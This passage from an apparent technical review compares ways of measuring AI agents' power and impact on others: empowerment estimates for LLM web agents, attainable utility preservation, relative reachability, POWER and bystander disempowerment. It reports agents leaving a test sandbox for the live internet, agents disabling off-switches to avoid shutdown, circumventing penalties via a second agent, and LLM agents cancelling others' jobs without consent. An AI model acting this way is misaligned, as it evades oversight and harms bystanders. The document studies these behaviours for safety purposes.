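| Counting, paraphrased | 0.011 | 0.302 | 0.082 | 0.438 |
| EELMA, paraphrased | 0.155 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.127 |

In the gridworld, counting performed very poorly, while EELMA still performed well. The Hanoi results conflict with each other. EELMA's average fell to less than a tenth of the true value, which is worse than counting, but its reported error for individual states was the smallest. The average is off by 0.27 bits, which doesn't fit a typical error of 0.127 unless the two calculations weight the states differently. The paper's main text describes the method as robust to varied language, but its appendix says only that EELMA "partially handles" it.

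The embedding model matters too, since it determines which texts count as similar. On the paraphrased gridworld, the error was 0.107 bits with an unchanged embedding model and 0.056 bits with a lightly adjusted one. Training collapsed when the whole embedding model was retrained.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated the empowerment of each state from a written definition and a summary of the recorded moves. Its ratings were 10 to 25 times too high. It was told to use a scale from 0 to 10, while the true averages were below 0.3 bits, so much of that gap may come from the scale.

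In both games, estimated empowerment rose and fell with average reward across versions of the agent. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. With more boxes or disks, agents used a smaller share of their available empowerment, calculated with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

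### Web browsing and customer service

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on sandboxed copies of websites. Song and colleagues used four of its domains: the code-hosting site GitLab, the forum Reddit, an online shop, and the shop's administration pages. They compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. They measured performance by discounted reward, so a success counted for less the more steps it took.

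The reported correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 in the three domains other than the shop. The paper labels these as rank correlations, but a rank correlation across four models without ties can't fall strictly between 0.8 and 1. Either the figures are a different kind of correlation, or they count repeated estimates for one model as separate points.

Much of the agreement comes from GPT-4o, which had both the highest empowerment and the highest reward in those three domains. On GitLab and Reddit, GPT-4o-mini had slightly more estimated empowerment than o3, although o3 earned more reward. The discount also affects the ranking, because it favors faster successes. On Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14%, but o3's successes took about 20 steps on average and GPT-4o's about 14. GPT-4o's estimated empowerment was 0.71 bits and o3's only 0.39, so ranking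 the two by empowerment would mislead an observer who cared about success and not speed.

Another test used three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, where agents act as customer-service staff and call software tools, for example to change a booking. On the airline tasks, empowerment and reward both rose with model size. Empowerment was 0.59 bits for the smallest model, 0.71 for the middle one and 0.74 for the largest.

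One analysis pooled all the domains of each benchmark and compared each measure's rank correlation with reward, to test whether simpler measures would do as well.

| Measure | WebArena | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (EELMA) | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Visitation entropy (how evenly an agent spreads over states) | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Action entropy (how varied its actions are) | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Coverage (how many of the possible states it reached) | −0.04 | −0.20 |
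| Number of steps in a run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Share of the recorded states that were distinct | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Empowerment has the highest correlation in both columns, but there are only 16 points for WebArena and six for τ-bench. To pass the usual 5% significance test, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 with 16 points and almost 0.9 with six. Song and colleagues write in their plain-language summary for the conference that empowerment "reliably predicts" performance in web browsing and customer service, which is a stronger claim than these pooled results support. The pooled correlations should be lower than those for single domains, because some websites give every agent more places to go. An observer should therefore compare agents on the same site.

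### High scores without success

In the shop, empowerment and reward were unrelated. GPT-4o had the highest estimated empowerment, 0.69 bits, but completed only 24 of 187 tasks, compared with 29 for GPT-4o-mini and 28 for o3. A typical task was to find the price range of a Canon photo printer. Song and colleagues suggest that more control over which pages the agents visited did not help because they could reach the right pages but had trouble reasoning about the prices.

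Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the sandboxed copy of Reddit but scored about as high on empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of 106 runs, it left the sandbox for outside addresses. More than half of those visits were to the real Reddit, and others were to its help site or a blank page. The researchers call this jailbreaking, although they also describe it as confusion between the copy and the real site. These visits made the later states more varied, which raised the empowerment estimate. The score was misleading as a measure of competence, but an observer worried about an agent's reach might well want it to rise when an agent leaves its test environment for the live internet.

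On τ-bench's retail tasks, the ranking of the models reversed. All three passed only 3–7% of the tasks, and the smaller ones invented many kinds of invalid tool call. Different mistakes produced different error messages, so the models' actions predicted the later text even though they did nothing useful for the customer. An agent's actions would likewise predict the contents of a notebook in which somebody recorded its every move. Song and colleagues define empowerment over the true state of the environment, but EELMA works from text, so an error message counts as much as a change to a customer's order if it is equally easy to predict.

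Counting only chosen variables, the remedy for the notebook, could help here too. When Ji and colleagues trained a simulated ant to play football, they compared control over all 42 variables of the scene with control over the ball's position alone. For a shop assistant, the observer could count only changes to orders and accounts, which should exclude the error messages from the count.

### The login study

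Song and colleagues also tested whether the estimate rises when an agent gains access. They turned off WebArena's automatic login to the shop's administration pages, so an agent had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182 of its runs, and GPT-4o without memory failed on all 20.

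Across the 182 runs of GPT-4o with memory, entries of valid credentials averaged 0.268 bits and entries of invalid ones averaged −0.094 (p < 0.001), even though the estimator had no reward or label marking logins as important. For passwords alone, the averages were 0.154 and −0.112. Valid usernames also scored higher than invalid ones, but with only 22 invalid entries the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

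The negative figure shows that the scale has an error of unknown size. C₁ depends on the action as well as the observation, so the error may differ between valid and invalid entries and may account for part of the gap.

The result is harder to interpret because valid usernames scored higher than valid passwords (0.448 bits versus 0.210, averaged over single entries), although a username alone does not give access. An agent that types the right username has probably already seen the page with the credentials, so the entry predicts a login soon afterwards without causing it. Prediction may be enough for a monitor that only has to flag such moments. The login was also necessary for the assigned tasks, so the study did not test whether EELMA can distinguish necessary access from access an agent should not have.

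### Does more control mean more reward?

The idea that empowerment indicates general ability rests on a theorem from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which Song and colleagues adapt to a single agent:

√E ≤ (β/e) J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) √E

E is effective empowerment, J is the agent's reward averaged over many possible goals, and e is about 2.718. β measures how strongly the agent favours actions with a higher expected reward. By this formula, doubling the guaranteed reward requires four times the empowerment.

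The theorem assumes a very long horizon, an environment where every state is reachable, and an agent that chooses each sequence of actions with probability proportional to exp(β × expected reward). It also assumes that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely.

The proof has two steps. First, the direct effect of the present actions fades over a very long horizon, so they predict the distant state only through what they reveal about the agent's goal. They therefore can't carry more information about that state than about the goal. Second, an agent of this kind reveals much about its goal only if it can gain enough reward by pursuing it, so the square of the reward limits this information. The theorem relies on the fact that a goal can shape both the present action and the later state, which is also why prediction differs from control.

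In the version Song and colleagues write out, J also contains a bonus for varied actions, so it isn't quite the task reward they measured on the websites. The assumption about rewards is even harder to accept for the websites, because most pages of an online shop are irrelevant to every task while a few matter to many.

Even when rewards are evenly spread, the theorem gives only a minimum and doesn't rank agents. Ji and colleagues prove a related minimum for an agent that can choose among several skills once it learns its goal, and show that a starting point with more empowerment can still be worse on average. The same is true in a small example where each room has an even chance of containing a prize worth 1, and a person who knows where the prizes are may try one door.

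- With two reliable doors, the person has 1 bit of empowerment and wins 0.75 on average.
- With three doors that each lead to the intended room 80% of the time and to each of the other two 10% of the time, empowerment is only 0.66 bits, but the average win is about 0.76.

Ji and colleagues show that when rewards favour some states over others, an agent's empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit to the agent is close to zero, because the agent controls things that don't affect its reward. Their results use skills instead of single actions, so they don't apply directly to EELMA's scores, but the retail agents with their many error messages are a practical example of the same mismatch.

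### Influence on others, and newer models

Song and colleagues state that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. If an agent's message changes a colleague's belief and the colleague acts on it a week later in another system, the agent's transcript will not show the effect. The experiments also measured only the agent's own control. GPT-4o's score rose when it logged in to the administration pages, but the estimate would have been the same even if the login had locked out a human administrator.

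The models in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and the three for which the paper lists WebArena success rates completed between 5% and 17% of the tasks in each domain. No published work appears to apply EELMA to a model released in 2026. Ji and colleagues cite the method in their October 2026 work, but they study agents in games and simulated robotics, not language models. So it is unknown whether the correlation with performance holds for agents that complete most of their tasks. Such agents may also act more consistently, which can lower their effective empowerment even when their actions matter a great deal.

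## Attainable utility: change in the ability to reach many goals

Attainable utility reflects the loss of the library in room 4, provided the goal space includes goals that need books. Empowerment does not, because the bystander still has five places to go.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for actions that change what it could achieve, even for goals unrelated to its task. Turner and colleagues designed it for training agents whose reward function may contain a mistake. For example, if the designers of a factory robot forget to include expensive equipment in the reward function, the robot may break the equipment. Correcting the reward function afterwards doesn't help, because the robot can no longer do what the designers wanted.

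### The penalty

The calculation uses Q-values. Q_R(s, a) is the expected total reward, according to reward function R, for a party that takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible for R. One of the actions, written ∅, is a "no-op", which means doing nothing for one step. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, and the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_Rᵢ(s, a) − Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary reward functions

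The penalty uses the absolute value of each change, so a gain for one goal can't cancel a loss for another. In the library, goals that require books become harder to reach and goals that require broken chairs become easier, and both changes add to the penalty.

Rewards have no natural unit, so the method divides the penalty by a scale. If all the auxiliary rewards are positive, the scale can be the total attainable utility after doing nothing:

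SCALE(s) = Σ Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The agent trains on R_AUP instead of its original reward R, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the agent itself stands in the hall and can later go through one door. It has four auxiliary reward functions, each worth 1 for reaching one particular room and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting. If it does nothing, it could still earn 1 under each function, so the scale is their sum, 4. If it locks doors 3 and 4 and has no key, its attainable utilities become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The total change is 2, and dividing by the scale gives a penalty of 0.5. At λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, this penalty reduces the agent's reward by about 0.34, so the agent will lock the doors only if doing so gains it more reward than that.

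Turner and colleagues also interpret the penalty as the distance between two points in a space with one dimension per auxiliary reward function. In this example, doing nothing is the point (1, 1, 1, 1) and locking the doors is (1, 1, 0, 0). The distance is the sum of the absolute differences along each dimension. Two situations that look alike, such as a closed door and a locked one, can be far apart in this space.

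Changes that the agent can quickly undo have little effect on its attainable utilities. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) prove in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that if the agent can move between two states, in either direction, in at most k steps, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for any reward function with values from 0 to 1. For five steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.996, that limit is about 5, while the highest possible attainable utility is 250.

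### Reachable states as goals

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* uses the states themselves as goals. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ], where the maximum is over all policies and N is the number of steps from x to y

It is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if the agent can't get there at all. Relative reachability is the average loss compared with a baseline state s′:

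d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all |S| states y

Earlier methods considered only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, so they counted breaking one vase as just as bad as breaking a hundred. The paper tests this with a box that blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box to the right, where the box remains movable, or take a shorter path and push it into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. Neither push is exactly reversible, since the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the older penalty therefore had no reason to avoid the corner and took the shorter path. Agents with a penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility pushed the box to the right, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

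Relative reachability is roughly the special case of attainable utility with one reward function per state. It requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, a million pairs for a thousand states, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) requires only the Q-values for the chosen reward functions. Relative reachability also gives all states the same weight, so a state that differs only in the position of a coffee cup counts as much as one in which a room is open.

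### Three baselines

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent also gets a penalty for changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal nearby. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it, a behavior known as interference, even though this didn't get them to the goal any sooner.

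The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it, the intact vase is a lasting difference from the baseline. With most variants of the penalty, agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) notes that some offsetting is desirable, such as when a robot closes a door it opened to fetch groceries.

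The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has done so far. Each effect counts once, when the agent causes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. Agents with this baseline behaved well in the tests with the sushi and the vase.

A one-step comparison can miss delayed effects, however. Suppose the designers will switch an agent off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now gives an attainable utility of 250. Doing nothing now gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though continuing to do nothing would reduce the attainable utility to 0. Comparing the two options after several further steps of doing nothing reveals this difference,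 because by then the agent is on in one case and off in the other. If the number of steps is fixed, the comparison still misses anything that happens later. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 post in which Turner presented AUP, warns that an agent could exploit this by delaying its impact until after the period the penalty covers.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent driving the car would get no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but that is hard to define without reference to the task.

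An observer who measures an agent without training it on the score needn't worry about offsetting, since the score gives the agent no incentive to do it. The inaction baseline then suits questions such as how much change an agent caused in a month, because it includes all the agent's effects and leaves out what would have happened anyway. The stepwise baseline is more useful for finding which action caused a change. Adding up the stepwise penalties would exaggerate the total change if, for example, the agent locked and unlocked the same door every hour.

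### Gains as well as losses

Relative reachability counts only losses, whereas AUP also counts gains, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better at the correct goal. Turner and colleagues justify this with the case of an agent that expects its designers to switch it off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything. Hiding from the designers raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal, so a penalty that counts only losses does not discourage it.

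In the relative reachability paper's off-switch test, agents with the inaction baseline disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses and left it alone if the penalty counted all changes. The paper adds that penalizing gains can also prevent an agent from making desirable changes.

Reporting gains and losses separately is better for an observer concerned about a bystander, because a sum of absolute changes gives the same score to an agent that opens a blocked room and one that blocks an open room.

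### Testing each choice in five small worlds

Turner and colleagues used five tests to compare the full method with versions that each changed one design choice. They used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, while a "model-free" version learned by trial and error and compared single steps.

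- **Options:** reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner.
- **Damage:** reach a goal without bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** leave an off-switch alone, even though being switched off prevents the agent from reaching the goal.
- **Offset:** rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back.
- **Interference:** reach a goal without stopping a pallet that is moving towards a person.

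| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
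| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In Correction, relative reachability and the losses-only version failed because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce any attainable utility. The model-free version failed because of the delayed effect described above, and it left the switch alone only when λ was greater than 1. With λ that high, an agent never finishes a task by reaching a goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so all its attainable utilities drop to zero, the penalty equals the scale, and a reward of 1 becomes 1 − λ, which is negative.

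Turner and colleagues explain the starting-state version the same way, but in the relative reachability paper, agents with a starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone. That result may therefore depend on implementation details.

Both agents that failed Offset used the inaction baseline. They put the vase back to avoid further penalties. Only the starting-state version failed Interference, because it stopped the pallet. The agent without a penalty passed both tests because it had no reason to undo or prevent anything.

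The results support using the stepwise baseline and counting all changes, but they don't show that random reward functions work better than reachable states. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted all changes. The test worlds are also tiny, and each has one possible side effect.

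### SafeLife

A harder test used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to the number of living neighbours. The game has billions of possible states, and the agent can disrupt a pattern just by walking up to it. The agent's task is to create or remove cells of certain colours. Green cells don't affect its reward, and the side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

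Turner and colleagues used a single, automatically generated auxiliary reward function. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain, then trained on its task with the AUP penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same standard algorithm (PPO) without a penalty.

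| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green cells to disturb | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

Agents trained with a simpler penalty for any difference from the starting position caused fewer side effects than AUP agents when removing cells and in the version with more green cells. But they earned less reward, and usually none when new cells appeared at random.

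AUP's advantage varied. In a separate set of runs on the easy task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Replacing the learned reward with a random function of the screen gave little benefit on most tasks, though it removed 48% of the side effects when new cells appeared at random. The agents in the main comparison played only the levels they had trained on, but in a further test with a new level for every episode, AUP could still reduce side effects considerably with a more detailed compression of the screen.

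The agent stopped moving altogether when the penalty's strength, λ, was too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses conformal calibration to adjust the strength of an AUP-style penalty during use. The method raises the strength after each violation and lowers it otherwise, so that the long-run violation rate stays within a chosen target.

### POWER: a level instead of a change

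AUP gives a score to an action. An observer may also want to know how much a party could achieve from where it is now, before anyone does anything. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines POWER for this purpose, as an adjusted average of attainable utility over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)], averaged over reward functions R drawn from D

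V*_R(s, γ) is the attainable utility of state s for reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the party is already in that state and can't change its reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each of the five places (the hall and its four rooms) has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a bystander who enters a room stays there. The best of n such rewards is n/(n + 1) on average, so the bystander's POWER is 5/6 (about 0.83) with the doors left alone and 3/4 with two of them locked. In the scrambled hall, the bystander can choose only between the hall's reward and the average of the four rooms' rewards, so the bystander's POWER is about 0.64.

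With random rewards, locking the doors lowers POWER by only 10%, because the bystander can usually settle for another room that is nearly as good. If the bystander instead needs one particular room, and each of the four is equally likely to be the one, the same locks reduce average attainable utility from 1 to 0.5, because the other rooms are worth nothing to them. POWER therefore depends heavily on the choice of D. If D contains only a reward for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

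POWER and AUP can therefore give different results for the same party. The caretaker with keys to every office has high POWER, but gets no AUP penalty for leaving the keys in a drawer. If a builder walls up one room and opens another that is just as easy to reach, everyone's average over the random rewards stays the same, and so does their POWER, but AUP would count both changes.

### Whose ability?

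An AUP penalty measures changes in what the agent itself could achieve. Naiff and Goel call AUP and relative reachability "indexical" for this reason. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers measuring what people can achieve instead, but finds that complicated and uses the agent's own abilities as a proxy.

The proxy can fail completely. Suppose the agent that locks doors 3 and 4 has the key and the bystander doesn't. Ignoring the time it takes to unlock a door, the results for the four goals, each of which is to reach a particular room, are as follows.

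| | Doors left alone | Locked, agent has no key | Locked, agent has the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average attainable utility | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bystander's average attainable utility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scaled AUP penalty | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The bystander loses the same two rooms in both locked halls, but the penalty is zero when the agent has the key. With discounting, it would be slightly above zero because unlocking a door takes time. If unlocking took one extra step at γ = 0.996, the scaled penalty would be 0.002.

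Adding more auxiliary goals doesn't solve the problem, because AUP treats a change as small if the *agent* can easily undo it, whether or not anyone else can. Even if one of the goals is to get the bystander into room 3, the agent can still achieve it by unlocking the door.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve at least one other goal. That other goal can be any computable goal over the agent's actions and observations, and the theorem sets no minimum size for the change. It therefore doesn't rule out a tiny penalty for an action that causes someone else a large loss.

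The main reply is that an agent's abilities and other people's are often linked. If a robot spills paint on a factory floor or breaks a machine, it loses the use of them along with everyone else. SafeLife provides some evidence for this, since preserving the agent's own abilities also protected green cells that it had no reward for protecting. The link is strong when the agent and the people around it depend on the same things and have similar access to them. It weakens when the agent has a key or password that others lack, or when people need something the agent doesn't, such as clean air. Distance can also weaken it, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect its effects far away.

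The agent's own abilities matter to a person if the agent will later do whatever that person asks, because preserving those abilities preserves what the person can achieve through it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a game in which a person tells an AI the correct goal only after it has started acting, and Turner gave a similar motivation in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). In the hall, a bystander who can ask the agent to unlock door 3, and knows that it will, has lost little. But a bystander is by definition someone the agent doesn't serve, so they can't count on this.

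The focus on the agent also leaves a loophole. Naiff and Goel report that an agent can get around a penalty on its own gains by building a second agent it doesn't control. The second agent can become powerful while the first agent's attainable utilities hardly change.

### Including other people's values

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other parties' prospects directly into an agent's objective. In their basic version, the agent finishes its task in some state s′, and other parties act afterwards. At that point it receives

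α₁ × (its own reward) + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′), summed over possible value functions V

Each V(s′) is the total reward that another party can expect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is the probability of that V. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and the others' expected reward, respectively. If α₂ = 1, there is no discounting, and the bystander is equally likely to want to reach any of four rooms, then locking two doors lowers the agent's overall reward by 0.5, with or without a key.

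In one of their experiments, two agents each have to make a box in a factory, but there is only one key. The learning agent receives its own reward plus α₂ times the reward of the other agent, which follows a fixed policy.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the learning agent does | Its reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
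| Between about 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key before leaving | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The learning agent loses 1 by returning the key and the other agent gains 90, so a weight just over 1/90 is enough to make returning it worthwhile. When the learning agent lets the other agent go first, it loses 8 and the other agent gains 8, so the behaviour changes again at a weight of 1.

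Alamdari and colleagues also consider other ways of combining people's prospects. One uses the lowest V(s′) instead of the average. Another replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and its value in the starting state, so that the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll. The average version moves the doll closer to most of them, and the worst-case version minimizes the distance for whoever is furthest away. The third version leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one agent worse off.

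An observer can use the part of the formula about other people without knowing the agent's own reward. However, the observer needs a list of goals that the bystanders might have, with probabilities, and Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to obtain one. They also note that different people's rewards may be on different scales, so adding them up requires a judgement about how much each person's gains and losses count.

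People's value functions also describe how well they will do under the policies they already follow, which may be worse than the best they could do. If a bystander never tries door 3, locking it doesn't change their expected reward, but it lowers their attainable utility for any goal that requires room 3. To measure what people could still achieve, an observer has to calculate the best available policy for each possible goal.

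## How much control an agent takes from bystanders

An observer can measure a bystander's loss without a list of goals by asking how much control the bystander has next to this agent, and how much they would have next to a different one. Yang and colleagues call the difference disempowerment. They take the bystander's effective empowerment (the information that the bystander's actions carry about later states) and add it up over an episode, with later steps counting for less:

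J_B(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ E_B(sₜ; π) ]

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A)

Here π_A is the AI agent's policy and π_ref is the reference policy. A positive D_B means the bystander has less control under π_A than under π_ref, and a negative D_B means they have more.

Suppose the bystander passes through the hall ten times in an episode, picks each of the five actions equally often, and there is no discounting. If the agent leaves the doors alone, each visit contributes 2.32 bits, for a total of 23.2. An agent that locks doors 3 and 4 every time reduces the total to 13.7 bits, so D_B is 9.5 bits. An agent that scrambles the doors reduces the total to 7.2 bits, so D_B is 16 bits.

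Counting reachable places ranks these two agents in the opposite order, because the count misses the loss of choice in the scrambled hall. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes both ways a robot can lower a person's empowerment. It can restrict where the person can go, or it can add noise between what they do and what happens. A scheduling assistant that keeps moving a colleague's meetings adds this kind of noise, even if every slot in the week remains possible.

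### Gains for one person at another's expense

The central theorem from Yang and colleagues concerns tradeoff actions, which raise the user's expected empowerment by at least some amount δ_U and lower the bystander's by at least δ_B, compared with the reference. An assistant that takes such actions more often than the reference does will disempower the bystander, provided that the resulting losses are larger than anything the rest of its behaviour could give back:

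η δ_B > ε_out

η is the extra probability that the assistant puts on tradeoff actions, added up over the states it visits. ε_out is a limit on how much its other behaviour can offset.

Suppose that locking doors 3 and 4 in the hall gives the user more control over the two rooms behind them. If the assistant locks them on all ten visits and the reference never does, η is 10 and each locking takes 0.95 bits of control from the bystander. The bystander loses control overall unless the assistant gives back at least 9.5 bits another way, for example by opening a second corridor.

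The theorem explains how an assistant can do damage without a hostile goal. The user's gain is enough to make the assistant repeat the action, and its objective doesn't include the bystander's loss. The theorem is less useful for prediction, because finding ε_out requires knowing most of what the assistant does to the bystander, and an observer who knows that could calculate D_B directly.

### Disempower-Grid

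To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds on 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each try to reach a goal square. Their rewards are independent, so one can succeed without the other failing. A third agent, the assistant, learns by trial and error over 1.25 million steps.

The assistant had one of four levels of capability. It could push adjacent boxes, push and pull them, move any box on the grid without having a body, or do that and also freeze the bystander for four steps. Its objective was either to increase the user's empowerment without access to anyone's goal or to help the user reach a known goal. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each combination of capability and objective. They estimated empowerment three steps ahead and used an assistant that moves at random as the reference.

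The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the combination. A more capable assistant didn't always disempower the bystander more. In an earlier set of hand-designed grids, an assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but it took about as much empowerment from the bystander. Pushing can also be irreversible, because a box pushed into a corner may be impossible to push out.

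The simplest way the assistants took control from bystanders was by blocking them. In one of the hand-designed grids, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway that the bystander needed, and it never pulled the box back. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. Other assistants created bottlenecks or left a bystander trapped in a corner.

The fourth way was freezing the bystander, which the assistant did more and more often during training, although its only objective was the user's empowerment. This is probably because a moving bystander gets in the user's way and makes the results of the user's actions harder to predict. Salge and Polani observe that control over a shared part of the world is a limited resource, so if one party has complete control, the other has none.

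These rates apply to layouts in which the user starts with little control and the bystander has a good deal to lose. The program that generates the layouts looks for a starting square where boxes can trap the user, puts boxes around it, and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path. Yang and colleagues also note that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one party can pass through at a time. An office with one meeting room has such a bottleneck, but many other settings don't.

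### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is joint empowerment, training the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried it on 110 versions of one grid, varying the positions of the goals and of a key that each person had to collect first. An assistant trained to maximize only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The other four all had a goal in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box across.

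In those 106 layouts, joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the other 48%. (In an appendix to the first version of the work, the counts are 51 layouts with a gain and 55 without, which would reverse the two percentages.) The gains were only about 2% above the level with a random assistant. The bystander earned more reward than under the user-only objective, but the user earned significantly less.

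Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) are more optimistic. Their one-page abstract for a cognitive science conference, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, describes extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. Their motivation is care work, where the person receiving care often has relatives and staff around them. The abstract contains no figures, and the grid results suggest that protecting the others would leave the person receiving care somewhat worse off.

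A similar drawback appeared when *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that could do each other favours at the risk of harming an absent team. Penalising harm to that team reduced the share of these favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less.

Adding up two people's empowerment also leaves open how much one of them may lose for the other's benefit. If both have 2 bits and an action would change this to 4 bits for the user and 1 for the bystander, the sum rises from 4 to 5, and the assistant takes the action. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine people's power differently:

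P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h), summed over all people h

I_h is one person's power in bits, and a larger ξ gives more weight to people with little power. With ξ = 1, the same action lowers P from 1 to 0.83, so an assistant that maximizes P would refuse it. If both people start with equal power, no gain for the user can make up for a loss of one bit or more for the bystander. Someone has to decide whether such a strict rule is right.

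Some AI agents already take control from bystanders when resources are scarce. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave four to sixteen simulated researchers one agent each and a shared overnight budget too small for all their jobs. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per episode, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually produced more total value than episodes of the same scenario without it. Judging the agents by total value alone would therefore usually make the interference look good for the group and overlook the researchers whose jobs lost their place in the queue.

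### What the rates leave out

Yang and colleagues count a layout as a case of disempowerment if D_B is above zero. A rate of 96% therefore means nearly all bystanders lost some control, but the loss could be a hundredth of a bit or all the control they had. Estimates from random samples also contain errors. If these errors are positive as often as negative, an assistant with no effect would count as disempowering in about half the layouts, so a rate near 50% is hard to interpret.

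The three-step horizon also limits what the scores can show. While a bystander is frozen for four steps, the three-step estimate can be as low as it would be if the bystander were locked in permanently. Only the total over an episode's 50 steps distinguishes the two cases.

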